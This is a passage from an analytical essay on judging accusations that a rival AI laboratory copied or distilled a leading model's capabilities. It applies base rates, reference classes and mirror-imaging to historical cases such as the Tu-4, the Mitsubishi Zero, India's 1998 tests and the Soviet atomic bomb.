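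Counting aircraft worked in 1947 partly because the airliner looked different from the three bombers, so it could not have been one of them flying past again. In 1955 identical aircraft flew past repeatedly, so a long procession was about as easy to stage with a small fleet as with a large one.

Deception changes the ratio by making a sign more common under the hypothesis that would not normally produce it. Suppose 60 percent of independent laboratories can produce convincing dated notes of failed experiments, but only 5 percent of thieves can. The notes then favour independent work by 12 to 1. If thieves learn that investigators look for such notes, and forgery raises the share of thieves who can produce convincing ones to 40 percent, the ratio falls to 1.5 to 1. Heuer suggests adding a column to the matrix for how easily someone could hide or fake each item, and who would have a reason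 to.

The accuser may also have a reason to plant evidence. An employee of the leader could put one of the leader's internal files in material said to come from the rival. Investigators can guard against this by getting the rival's product from an ordinary customer themselves and recording everyone who handles it.

An analyst can also take the suspicion of deception too far by treating the notes as a sign of forgery, and so of theft, while also treating their absence as a sign of theft. Under each hypothesis, the probabilities of finding notes and of not finding them add up to 1, so if finding them makes theft more likely, not finding them must make it less likely.

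### Records that show independent work

An accused laboratory cannot prove that it never copied anything, but it can produce documents that would be unlikely to exist if it had copied the capability. These records should show people choosing between methods before they knew which would succeed, and abandoning some of them. A large archive is not enough, because copying also produces a great deal of genuine, dated paperwork. Tupolev's team started from a finished B-29 and, Smithsonian magazine reports, analysed some 105,000 parts and made 40,000 detailed drawings.

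The records also have to show that the research led to the disputed product. Tupolev had been designing his own long-range bomber, which Stalin cancelled when he ordered the copy that became the Tu-4. Papers from that project would have been real evidence of independent research, but they would not have shown where the Tu-4 came from. Similarly, a laboratory could have a real research programme and release a model that draws little on it.

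The most useful documents for an AI laboratory would include:

- the full history of changes to its training code, with dates and names
- logs of training runs, including those that failed or that the team stopped early
- checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training
- a list of all training data and where each part came from, including the examples used for fine-tuning
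- bills and usage records for the computers that did the training

Checkpoints are especially valuable because an examiner can test them. If the capability grew gradually over several months of the laboratory's own experiments, the laboratory's claim of independent work is more credible. If it appeared suddenly when the team added a data set of unknown origin, the examiner can investigate that data set next. A reliably dated checkpoint that had the capability before outsiders could use the leading model would rule out distillation from that model.

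Dates are more reliable when they come from records held outside the laboratory. A laboratory can rewrite its own files, but would find it much harder to alter a cloud provider's invoices or a paper it submitted to a conference. Examiners can also check whether the records agree. A failed run should appear in the training log and in the computer usage records for the same period, and probably in an engineer's messages. Forging hundreds of records that agree with one another takes far more work than forging one.

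Most laboratories would refuse to give such records to a competitor because the records contain their own secrets, so the accused laboratory's refusal to do so has a ratio close to 1. An independent examiner could instead read the records in confidence and publish only the conclusions. If other laboratories usually accept these terms and the accused one does not, its refusal counts somewhat against it. Even an examiner with full access has to check each route separately, since a complete history of the training code would not show where the fine-tuning data came from.

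## Base rates of espionage and of independent convergence

The calculations so far have started from invented odds. In a real case the analyst needs a base rate, and that choice can matter more than the evidence. Suppose she learns that a rival's staff opened hundreds of accounts with the leading laboratory shortly before they trained their model, and she gives this a likelihood ratio of 4. If she was already 90 percent sure that the rival had copied something, that probability rises to 97 percent (odds of 9:1 become 36:1). If she thought there was a 10 percent chance that copying explains most of the model's gain, that probability rises to 31 percent (odds of 1:9 become 4:9).

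Both answers can be right, because someone can take something without gaining much from it. The example slightly overstates the evidence for a large gain, since the accounts are mainly evidence of taking.

Both starting figures are estimates, not counts. The 90 percent figure for distillation by a large Chinese laboratory is defensible, given the Reuters review of Chinese papers and patents and the September 2026 advisory in which American agencies accused six companies. The 10 percent figure is closer to a guess, because few people have measured how much copied material contributes to a product. Kao (2025) writes that systematic evidence on the economic consequences remains limited even for espionage in general.

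### Choosing the reference class

A reference class should contain past cases that resemble the present one in relevant ways, but a rival laboratory can belong to several classes at once. It may be an AI company, a Chinese company, a fast follower and the target of an accusation, and each of these groups has its own rate of copying.

Patent suits show how much the choice of reference class can matter. A company can infringe a patent without knowing about it, so the defendant may have copied the invention or developed it independently. In *Copying in Patent Law*, Cotropia and Lemley (2008) tried to find out which is more common. In a random sample of 193 complaints, only 21 alleged copying. Among 1,871 decided cases, 129 included an allegation of copying, and courts found copying in 33. Those 33 are about 2% of all the decided cases but about a quarter of the cases where copying was alleged.

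| Reference class | Courts found copying | Probability after evidence with a ratio of 4 | Ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,871 decided cases | 1.8% | 7% | 56 |
| The 129 cases with an allegation of copying | 26% | 58% | 3 |

With the same evidence, an analyst would nearly clear the rival if she used the first class and lean towards copying if she used the second. The second class fits an accusation of theft better, because someone has already alleged copying. But choosing it already accounts for the accusation, so she should not count the leader's complaint as further evidence.

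Both rates are also uncertain. A patent holder can win without proving copying, so it may not allege it and the court may have no reason to rule on it. The true rate of copying could therefore be higher. But proof of copying can increase the damages, so patent holders have a reason to allege it when they can. The rate also varies by industry. Drug and chemical cases accounted for two-thirds of the findings of copying, while courts found copying in less than 1 percent of computer and software cases. AI laboratories probably study one another more closely than most patent defendants study the patent holder, which is a reason to expect more copying among them.

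The analyst can reduce the risk of a misleading estimate by choosing the reference class before she works out what it implies, and by repeating the calculation with at least one other defensible class. If the estimates all fall on the same side of 50 percent, the choice of class matters less. If they don't, as is the case here, she should tell her readers, who might otherwise think the conclusion rests on the evidence alone.

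### What the counts of espionage measure

CSIS, a Washington research centre, lists 224 publicly reported instances of Chinese espionage directed at the United States since 2000, including Sinovel's theft of AMSC's software. Of these, 54 percent sought commercial technology. An earlier edition of the list, *Survey of Chinese-linked Espionage in the United States Since 2000* (2022), had 152 instances.

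The "instances" that CSIS lists vary widely in size. One entry covers hackers who broke into at least 48 chemical and defence companies, while others cover a single employee. The targeting of 23 gas pipeline companies between December 2011 and June 2012 appears twice, under the dates of two government statements. Other counts use different units. Jensen (2023) told Congress that one dataset contains 90 cyber campaigns associated with China since 2000, whereas CSIS lists 104 instances of Chinese cyber espionage in ten years.

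CSIS warns that its list is probably incomplete. It also says that the increase after 2009 could reflect more spying or more reporting, as the American government became more willing to name China. The list omits spying on American companies inside China and more than 1,200 lawsuits over intellectual property.

The list has no denominator, which is the main difficulty for an analyst. Fifty-four percent of 224 is about 121 instances. If Chinese companies matched 1,000 Western products over the same period, the rate would be about 12 instances per 100 products. If they matched 10,000, it would be about one. If only one theft in five became public, the figures would be about 60 and 6. Nobody knows which of these numbers is closest, and many entries do not show whether anyone turned the stolen information into a product. The list is good evidence that companies can acquire capabilities through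 theft, but an analyst cannot use it to calculate the probability that a particular capability was stolen.

FBI figures cover suspected cases. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2025), FBI Director Christopher Wray said in January 2022 that over 2,000 investigations concerned Chinese government attempts to steal information and technology. The Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021) reports that Wray gave Congress a similar figure in April 2021 and described it as an increase of 1,300 percent in a few years.

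Prosecutions for economic espionage did not increase in the same way. The Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, co-led a study that found 190 cases with 276 defendants between 1996 and 2020 under the Economic Espionage Act, the 1996 law against stealing trade secrets. MIT Technology Review reports that 105 of the cases date from Barack Obama's eight-year presidency and 52 from between 2016 and 2020, so the yearly number changed little. The extra investigations may have found nothing, or they may have led to other charges. Either way, an analyst would infer a very large increase in theft from the FBI's figure but hardly any change from the prosecutions.

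The most detailed figures on outcomes come from an earlier study by the same researcher, *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (Kim, 2018), which examined 136 cases with 187 defendants charged under the act between 1997 and 2015. In 48 percent of the cases the thief allegedly meant to benefit an American company or person, and in 34 percent a Chinese entity. A laboratory that suspects only foreign rivals would therefore overlook the most common kind of case.

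Kim sorted the defendants by name. Of those with Chinese names, 21 percent were never found guilty of espionage or another serious crime, compared with 11 percent of those with Western names. These figures include people who admitted only to making false statements and received probation. Kim acknowledges that some of these defendants may have been guilty, but suggests that prosecutors may read ambiguous evidence as conclusive when the suspect is Asian. Stanford SCCEI's *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act* similarly reports that defendants of Chinese heritage were more likely to have their cases dismissed or to be acquitted.

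In *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US*, Mulvenon disputes Kim's methods and argues that the key variable is nationality, not ethnicity. CSIS also separates the two, and considers Americans of Chinese descent very unlikely to be recruited. If that is right, a reference class of everyone with a Chinese name combines groups with very different rates of espionage.

A 79 percent chance of guilt, the complement of Kim's result, would be a poor starting point for judging a suspect, because these defendants reached court only after investigators had collected evidence such as e-mails and copied files. An analyst who starts at 79 percent and then adds the e-mails in her own case counts that kind of evidence twice. The sample also leaves out suspects charged under other laws, such as the physicist Xiaoxing Xi, whose wire-fraud case collapsed. Kim's search of court records also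 missed 43 relevant cases, which he found by comparing it with a law firm's database.

The outcomes of the Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, also look different depending on what one counts. The Los Angeles Times reported that by September 2021 the initiative had led to 12 prosecutions of people at academic institutions and four convictions. Rowe, in the *William & Mary Law Review*, found that almost all the prominent professors in the cases she studied had been convicted of some crime, but none had been charged with economic espionage.

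Many of the cases were about disclosure. Prosecutors accused Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, of defrauding two federal agencies by hiding a part-time job at a Chinese university. Thomas (2022), in *‘China Initiative’ Prosecutions Winding Down*, reports that a judge acquitted him of the fraud, though he still received some punishment. Counting such convictions as thefts would exaggerate how often researchers steal technology. But the lack of espionage charges does not prove that no professor stole anything, because prosecutors bring the charges they think they can prove.

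### One AI prosecution

There have been too few prosecutions over AI secrets to estimate a rate, and the best-known one would have been counted differently in January 2026 than in September. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Prosecutors said that three years later, while an early-stage Chinese company was trying to recruit him, he began stealing information about the hardware and software Google uses to train large AI models. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending to benefit a foreign government or its agents, or knowing that the theft will benefit them. The Justice Department announced in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that he had stolen the secrets for the benefit of the People's Republic of China.

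In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence about the Chinese government, but let the theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He saw no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, and concluded that Ding had only hoped to make money from the government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Ding was sentenced to one day short of a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He has appealed.

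For base rates, the case now counts as a trade-secret theft but not as espionage for the Chinese state. It counts as a capability that a rival gained by theft only if someone can show that a rival used the files, which the prosecutors did not need to prove.

It also shows that the record depends on which thefts are detected and prosecuted. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that Google detected the theft and reported it. Other companies never notice a theft, or keep quiet about it, as AMSC did at first for fear of offending Sinovel. Prosecutors then choose which reports to pursue. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that in April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought this case if it had involved a different country. If he is right, similar thefts for rivals in other countries are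 missing from the court records, and China's share looks larger than it is.

Rates for companies are also easy to confuse with rates for people. A high probability that some rival has copied from a laboratory gives very little reason to suspect any particular employee. Research from the Cato Institute identified 1,485 people convicted of espionage or related offences on American soil between 1990 and 2019, of whom 184 came from China. It put the annual chance that a person born in China would commit such an offence at 1 in 404,000. At that rate, a laboratory with 500 Chinese-born employees would have, on average, one spy about every 800 years. This is surely too low, because the figure covers only people whom the authorities caught, and most people have no valuable secrets to steal. But even if the true rate for AI engineers were a hundred times higher, the laboratory would average one spy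 every eight years, and nearly all of the 500 would be innocent.

### How often separate groups reach the same result

The base rate of independent invention has been studied for longer than that of espionage. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at roughly the same time. They argued that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on a single inventor. In one famous case, Alexander Graham Bell beat Elisha Gray to the patent office with the telephone by a few hours. Brian Potter, quoted in *(Roughly) Daily* (2025), calls such cases common.

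The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, arguing that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries appear to have a single discoverer only because other people dropped the same work once they learned they had been beaten. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 were made by two people or teams and two were made by nine.

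These lists show that several people can have the same idea at once, but not how often it happens. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that their compilers looked for examples and did not survey all ideas. The 148 inventions could be most of the important ones or a tiny fraction. The lists also leave out work that people abandoned, as Merton noted, which would lead them to undercount independent discoveries.

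The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found a better record in structural biology. Scientists in that field deposit protein structures in a shared databank, which usually keeps them confidential until publication. If two teams deposit the same structure before either becomes public, they probably worked it out separately. Hill and Stein used such cases to study scientists who lose a race, and found that they were only 2.5 percent less likely to publish. So in this field, most of the work that Merton worried about still gets published once a team has deposited a structure, though teams that gave up earlier remain unrecorded.

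AI has no such databank. A laboratory could create a similar record by depositing dated, sealed descriptions of its unpublished methods with a third party. If a rival then released the same method, both sides could show what they had before the release.

The rate of independent convergence also depends on how detailed the match is. An analyst who takes a base rate from lists of broad inventions and applies it to a detailed match, such as two training runs that share the same 40 unusual settings, will greatly overestimate the probability of independent development.

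### R1 and Kimi k1.5

DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 came out within a day of each other in January 2025. Both teams used reinforcement learning without the more elaborate methods of searching through a tree of possible next steps or using a separate model to grade each step. On the 2024 AIME, k1.5 scored 77.5 percent, close to R1's 79.8. Unlike R1, however, k1.5 could interpret images, and the teams used different learning algorithms.

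Nobody can copy a model and train a new one in a day, so neither laboratory based its model on the other's release. They could still have drawn on a common source, since both had four months to study o1, could read the same papers, and could have obtained answers from the same American models. The two releases make it more believable that a capable laboratory could produce a reasoning model within months of seeing o1, but they do not show that either laboratory did so without OpenAI's outputs.

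The timing is less remarkable than it looks. Suppose six laboratories were trying to reproduce o1, and each was equally likely to release its model on any day in a 120-day period. Any two given laboratories would have a 2.5 percent chance of releasing within a day of each other. But six laboratories make 15 pairs, and the chance that at least one pair would release that close together is about 32 percent. A shared deadline would raise that chance further, and Chinese New Year, which fell on 29 January that year, may have been one.

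One pair of models also can't establish a base rate. An analyst would need to know how many laboratories tried to reproduce o1, how long each took, and which used its outputs. Laboratories that failed are the hardest to find because they had nothing to announce.

### When a model is on the trend

Measurements from late 2026 suggest that a gap of a few months between rivals is ordinary, though accusations of theft often begin with surprise at how soon a rival caught up. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated from benchmark scores that the best model with downloadable weights, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October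 2026), found a wider gap in cybersecurity.

If a country's laboratories have regularly caught up in about six months, whatever produced their earlier models is enough to explain another that takes six months. Suppose that 60 percent of ordinary releases fall close to the trend, but only 30 percent of releases based on newly stolen weights do, because a thief could usually release sooner. Falling close to the trend then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 for such a theft, which lowers a prior of 10 percent to about 5 percent.

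However, the trend may already reflect copying, since the American agencies allege that Chinese laboratories have been distilling American models for years. Suppose these laboratories would be ten months behind without the leaders' outputs and are six months behind with them. An analyst who assumes that the trend reflects only independent work would see nothing unusual in a new model that arrives six months behind, even though copying shortened the lag by four months.

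This objection means that the trend cannot show how much a long-standing practice contributes, though a model on the trend still need not involve any new theft. To estimate that contribution, an analyst could check what happens when access changes. If a leader closes its rivals' accounts and the gap then widens, the rivals were probably relying on its outputs. The test can fail if the rivals switch to another leader, as DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly did after Anthropic tightened its safeguards. The analyst could also compare skills. Training on a leader's answers can improve a rival's model at writing code, but it does much less to help the rival's engineers run thousands of chips efficiently. If the rival is catching up in both, distillation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

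Choosing the trend raises the problem of reference classes again. A rival that takes five months to catch up looks slow if the usual gap is three months and quick if it is seven. The measurements by Raschka and Epoch AI compare downloadable models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. They also cover only released models, and laboratories that train specifically for popular benchmarks will seem closer to the lead than they are. If a laboratory that has always been a year behind suddenly catches up to its country's trend, its own history is the better comparison, and the jump needs explaining.

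A model may be well ahead of the trend because of luck or a good idea, especially if people examine only the most successful follower. If each of ten followers has a 5 percent chance of doing that well without any new copying, the chance that at least one will is about 40 percent. The analyst should therefore estimate how often the best of ten followers would do that well, rather than a typical one.

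Officials deciding whether to look for a break-in mainly need to know how far a model departs from the trend. Officials considering tighter limits on access to American models would find it more useful to know how far behind the followers would be without copying. Measurements of the present gap do not show this.

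## Mirror-imaging and other assumptions about the rival

An analyst's estimate of how fast a rival could have caught up without copying depends on her beliefs about the rival's staff, money and methods. She seldom knows these directly, so she fills the gaps with assumptions. If she assumes the rival works as her own side does, she is mirror-imaging. She may also make the opposite assumption, that the rival is so different that it can only copy.

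### India's nuclear tests

Heuer says an analyst is mirror-imaging when she reasons, "if I were running the Indian Government". She is then predicting her own behaviour rather than India's. In 1977, for example, American agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa, which later built six bombs. Many officials dismissed the evidence because they could think of no enemy against whom South Africa could use such a weapon.

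American intelligence gave no warning before India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The Hindu nationalist BJP had just come to power after promising to "induct" nuclear weapons into India's arsenal. The CIA's director asked a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, to find out what had gone wrong.

Jeremiah partly blamed what he called the "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set". American officials expected Indian politicians to drop a campaign promise once in office, as Western politicians often do. They also thought no government would give up so many economic benefits for a test. But the BJP's previous government had lasted only 13 days, and Jeremiah thought this gave the party a reason to act quickly.

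Mirror-imaging was only part of the failure. When Jeremiah was asked how much to blame American intelligence and how much to credit Indian secrecy, he answered, "About equal." India had learned from earlier American protests which preparations the United States could detect, and few Indian officials knew about the tests beforehand. The analysts' prediction also had some basis in India's own conduct. Richelson (2006) notes in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* that India had called off a test in 1995 under American pressure, which may have helped convince analysts that it would do so again. That inference was reasonable, but India had a different government by the time of the tests.

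The analysts could have been useful without predicting the tests. Heuer's closing chapter, *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, argues that even a 25 percent chance of a test might have justified putting satellites and other collection systems on alert. Similarly, a laboratory that thinks theft is unlikely may still have good reason to check its access logs.

### How each assumption can cause either error

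Mirror-imaging and its opposite can each produce a false accusation or hide a theft:

| Assumption | How it produces a false accusation | How it hides a theft |
|---|---|---|
| The rival is like us | "They would need what we needed," so a cheaper route looks like theft | "They would not risk stealing, because we would not" |
| The rival can only copy | "They could not have invented this," so any good product looks stolen | "They could not make use of our secrets," so nobody guards them |

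The last of these mistakes is the least obvious. A similar belief led most aviation experts to dismiss the 1946 report of a Soviet copy of the B-29.

Analysts who believe that a rival can only copy often make two errors. They underestimate the rival at first, and if they still hold the belief when it produces something excellent, they conclude that it must have stolen the design.

### The Mitsubishi Zero

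The Zero was the Japanese navy's main fighter in the Second World War. It entered service in 1940 and surprised most American airmen by outclassing the American fighters it met in the first months of the Pacific war.

According to Pyke's *Blinded by the Rising Sun?*, American analysts were right in the 1920s that Japan depended on foreign aircraft designs, but Japanese engineers had become independent by 1937. By then Japan had closed its factories and air bases to most foreign observers, who therefore had little new information to correct the old view. A report from July 1937 still described a "dearth of local inventive ability".

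Analysts then fitted new evidence to this belief. One report described the G3M, a bomber that Japan had designed itself, as a copy of a German Junkers, and another described it as a Heinkel with Junkers ailerons. This disagreement should have been a warning, since observers of a close copy ought to agree on the original. In November 1940, an American naval attaché reported that the Zero, a single-engine plane, was based on a Dutch fighter and had one engine pulling and another pushing.

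Washington also received much better reports. Claire Chennault, a retired American officer who advised the Chinese air force, had a captured Japanese army fighter, the Type 97, tested against foreign aircraft in 1939. He sent the results to American military intelligence. Bergin's *Claire Lee Chennault and the Problem of Intelligence in China* recounts that the War Department replied that its experts thought an aircraft with such performance was impossible to build. In late 1940 Chennault brought data on the Zero to Washington, but nobody there distributed them.

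Bergin relies partly on Chennault's memoirs, and Chennault had reason to portray himself as the man nobody listened to. But he was not the only source. In May 1941 the Chinese shot down a Zero over Chengdu and measured the wreckage. Warbird Forum's *Sussing out the 'Chengdu Zero'* reproduces their data sheet, which gives a top speed of 314 miles per hour and a range of 1,207 miles with an external fuel tank. The American naval attaché sent the accompanying drawings to the Navy Department, and Chennault gave them to the War Department, which ignored them. The aircraft's tail was missing, so the Chinese had wrongly drawn one like the Type 97's. This probably contributed to American volunteer pilots in Burma mistaking army fighters for Zeros.

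Mirror-imaging made the Americans' underestimate worse. In January 1941 an assistant naval attaché sat in a Zero's cockpit at an exhibition and recorded its weight and engine power. Some readers of his report accused him of describing the aircraft as lighter and faster than it was. American engineers could not understand why anyone would build such a light fighter, because they would not have built one themselves.

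The Japanese had good reasons to make the Zero light. Google Arts & Culture's *Mitsubishi A6M Zero Fighter* explains that the navy wanted a fighter that could escort bombers to distant targets in China, and that the designers knew low weight would help both range and manoeuvrability. They also had less powerful engines than their foreign competitors. According to HistoryNet, the chief designer, Jiro Horikoshi, had holes drilled in the internal parts wherever possible and used a new alloy that made the main wing spar 30 percent lighter. He also left out armour for the pilot. American designers had less need to save weight because they had stronger engines.

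Pyke judges that the underestimate contributed to the early American defeats in the Pacific but did not cause them. The same analysts had correctly reported that Japan was short of machine tools, skilled workers and spare parts, and these shortages crippled its air power later in the war. It would therefore also have been a mistake to treat Japan as America's equal in every respect.

After the Zero proved itself, people began to say it was a copy. Old Tokyo's *Mitsubishi A6M2 “Zero”, c. 1940* quotes an account in which American experts early in the war took it for a version of an American or European aircraft. Proposed originals include the Hughes H-1 racer, the Vought V-143 fighter and the Gloster F.5/34, a British prototype. An online discussion, *Vought fighter/Mitsubishi Zero*, quotes a reminiscence by someone who examined a crashed Zero in Melbourne and thought it "almost an exact copy"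 of the Vought.

As with bombers, a similar outline is weak evidence of copying. But Japan had bought the V-143 in 1937, so its engineers could have copied it. HistoryNet concludes that they almost certainly copied its landing gear and retraction mechanism. The Zero also had an American-designed propeller, Swiss-designed cannon, and instruments and engine accessories that Japanese companies made under foreign licences.

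Historians nevertheless regard the aircraft as a Japanese design. Jon Guttman traces it to the A5M, an earlier fighter by Horikoshi's team. The A5M's wheels did not retract, which may explain why the team would have wanted the Vought's landing gear. Without the Vought, Mitsubishi would have had to find another retraction mechanism, but it would still have had the light structure that gave the Zero much of its range and agility. Copying therefore counts as a minor contribution on the scale used earlier for R1.

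### Assumptions about AI laboratories

Analysts make similar assumptions about Chinese AI laboratories. Within weeks of R1's release, Mok described several that did not hold for DeepSeek. His evidence concerns one company in early 2025, so an analyst judging a newer model has to check each assumption again.

The first assumption is that the rival used very little computing power. DeepSeek reported that training V3 had cost $5.576 million, or 2.788 million hours of chip time at $2 an hour. This figure left out earlier research, failed experiments and the cost of buying the chips, while the billions that American companies were spending included data centres that would also serve customers. Comparing the two directly could easily make V3 look impossible to build without theft. An analyst should therefore check whether a rival really used so little before asking how it managed.

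Analysts may also wrongly assume that American export controls leave a Chinese laboratory with no good chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules of October 2022. Chinese companies were able to buy such chips before Washington restricted them a year later. Scarcity also gave DeepSeek a reason to find methods that needed less computing, much as weak engines gave Horikoshi a reason to save weight. Assuming that the controls had no effect would be just as wrong, because DeepSeek described limited computing power as its main constraint and put its disadvantage at a factor of four.

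DeepSeek hired mainly new graduates and doctoral students from top Chinese universities and let them choose much of their own work. An American laboratory that recruits experienced researchers from around the world might doubt that recent graduates could build a leading model. Mok remarks that the company looked as "Silicon Valley" as it could be. This resemblance can also mislead an analyst if she assumes that the company faces the same legal risks as a Californian start-up and would be equally afraid to copy.

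Assumptions about a company's ties to the state can also cause either error. Mok thought it unlikely that the state had planned DeepSeek's rise, since the company began as a side project of the hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng. An analyst who believes that every Chinese company follows state orders may treat any Chinese government hacking as evidence against DeepSeek. If she instead assumes that private companies in China are as separate from the government as those in her own country, she may never ask whether the state gave DeepSeek stolen files.

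Openness is similarly ambiguous. People at a laboratory that guards its model weights may suspect that a rival releases its own because they cost little to develop, while others may think that a company that publishes so much has nothing to hide. DeepSeek published its weights and methods but not its training data, so its openness didn't show whether it had distilled another company's model.

Some people in China also believe that Chinese companies mostly copy. Liang thought that most of them were used to following others, which he blamed on a lack of confidence and of skill in organising talented people, not a lack of capital.

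### Testing the assumptions

Contrary evidence alone often fails to dislodge an assumption. Heuer describes a study by Abraham Ben-Zvi of five failures to foresee a surprise attack. In all five, specific reports of preparations conflicted with a general belief about the enemy, and the belief prevailed. Ben-Zvi chose cases that ended badly, so his study cannot show how often such beliefs are right, but it gives analysts good reason to question them deliberately before a crisis.

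The CIA's primer sets out a key assumptions check for this purpose. In the invented case of Aster and Brook, suppose that Aster's analysts think Brook must have stolen the capability because it has too few chips to have developed it alone. They would take four steps:

1. Write down the conclusion and the reasoning behind it.
2. List everything the reasoning takes for granted, including what nobody has said aloud. Here the analysts assume that they know how many chips Brook has, and that Brook would need about as many as Aster did.
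3. Ask why each assumption must be true, whether it was true once but no longer is, and what would show it to be false.
4. Keep the assumptions that the conclusion cannot do without, and decide what information would undermine each one.

The third step would have helped with the Zero, because the assumption that Japan copied foreign aircraft had been correct 15 years earlier.

Heuer also recommends checking how much the conclusion changes if an assumption is wrong. Suppose that the odds of theft start at 1 to 4, and that 60 percent of rivals who match a leader through theft have as few chips as Brook. If no training method needs fewer chips, perhaps only 2 percent of those who match a leader independently have so few. If one does, perhaps 30 percent have so few.

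| What the analysts assume | Probability of theft |
|---|---|
| No cheaper method exists | 88% |
| A cheaper method is as likely as not | 48% |
| A cheaper method exists | 33% |

Aster's analysts would therefore learn more by finding out whether a cheaper method works than by making a more exact count of Brook's chips.

They can also reason from the rival's position using Heuer's "thinking backwards" exercise, in which they would assume that Brook stole nothing and work out what must have happened six months before the release, six months before that, and so on. This gives them events to look for, such as chip orders, new staff and early papers. *Improving Intelligence Analysis* warns that developing a hypothesis in detail usually makes it seem more likely, so they should repeat the exercise assuming theft.

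Heuer says that imagining the rival's thoughts is not enough, and that a group has to role-play the parts. He has run useful games in a single day, starting from the real situation and one invented intelligence report. Aster could ask a group to plan how Brook would catch up, given Brook's budget, chips and staff and the research that was public when Aster released its model. If everyone in the group has worked only at Aster, they will probably plan as Aster would, so the group needs people who know Brook or laboratories like it. After the Indian tests, Jeremiah similarly urged the agencies to consult outside experts, including Indians.

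A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view, whether or not she believes her own case. She picks the assumptions that look weakest, looks for evidence that contradicts them, and presents the best case for another explanation. Her colleagues may hear her out only as a formality. Jeremiah expected some CIA analysts to say they had already tested contrary views on India, but noted that they had still reached the same answer as they had for the past decade. A manager can make the exercise harder to ignore by requiring a written reply to each objection.

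### Team A and Team B

When experts disagree, an agency can have two teams argue from the same evidence. The best-known attempt went badly. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, allowed outside experts (Team B) to compete with the agency's own analysts (Team A) in assessing Soviet strategic forces. A presidential advisory board had pressed for the exercise because some of its members thought the CIA was underestimating the Soviet threat. Team B had three panels, and the historian Richard Pipes led the most controversial one, on Soviet objectives.

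Pipes's panel accused the CIA of mirror-imaging. American officials mostly thought nobody could win a nuclear war, and the panel argued that analysts had wrongly attributed this view to Soviet leaders. The criticism had some merit, since Soviet military writers did discuss how to fight and win such a war, and the CIA's estimates had focused on counting weapons.

But the panel replaced the CIA's assumption with one of its own, that Soviet leaders were seeking superiority, and interpreted doubtful evidence to fit it. It found no sign that the Soviet navy had deployed a way of detecting submarines without sound, and suggested that this might mean the navy had deployed one secretly. It also predicted that the Soviet Union might have produced about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the number it actually had.

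The organisers had made this kind of error likely by deliberately choosing panel members who were more pessimistic about Soviet intentions than the CIA was. No third team argued that the CIA was too pessimistic. The two sides were also poorly matched, because some of the CIA's analysts were young and had to debate well-known professors and former senior officials. By the end of the year the dispute had leaked to the newspapers and become part of the political fight over arms control. The Senate Intelligence Committee later criticised the one-sided membership and the leaks.

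A laboratory or government using competing teams to judge an accusation of theft can avoid some of these problems by choosing members for their knowledge and giving both teams people of similar standing. It can also have each team write down what would change its mind before seeing the evidence, then have a panel with no stake in either laboratory hear both cases in private. If all the challengers already believe that the rival stole the model, the exercise can show that the original analysts were too slow to suspect theft, but it is unlikely to show that they were too quick.

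## Cases in which copying was missed

General Leslie Groves had run the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In June 1948 he wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviet Union would have needed at least ten years to build a bomb even if the United States had sent it complete blueprints at the end of the war. The Soviet Union tested a bomb fourteen months later. Its designers had already received a description of the American bomb from a spy inside the Manhattan Project.

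### The Soviet atomic bomb

Groves changed his forecast several times. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* records three forecasts from the autumn of 1945: seven to ten years at a peacetime pace, then five to twenty years, then probably fifteen to twenty. Groves thought Soviet scientists could work out the physics within a few years, but he doubted Soviet industry, and American industrialists encouraged that doubt. According to Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, an official of the chemical company DuPont told Groves that Soviet mechanics had let the machinery "pound itself to death" at an ammonia plant DuPont had built in Moscow. Groves also knew that he had secretly gained control of 97 percent of the world's known uranium.

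Houghton calls this mirror-imaging, because Groves assumed that the Soviet Union would have to build the bomb the way the United States had. Groves also believed that the Soviets could not use American secrets. On that view, even blueprints would not help them, so a forecaster had no reason to ask whether any had been stolen. Gordin finds that none of the American forecasts explicitly allowed for espionage. Forecasters had good reason to consider it after September 1945, when Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with papers that exposed a British physicist on the atomic project as a Soviet source.

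The CIA's analysts considered espionage, but Steury (2005) reports in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that they expected the Soviet shortage of rich uranium ore to cancel out any benefit from it. In October 1946 they predicted a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1953 was the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. Steury remarks that their forecasts became less accurate as they became more precise.

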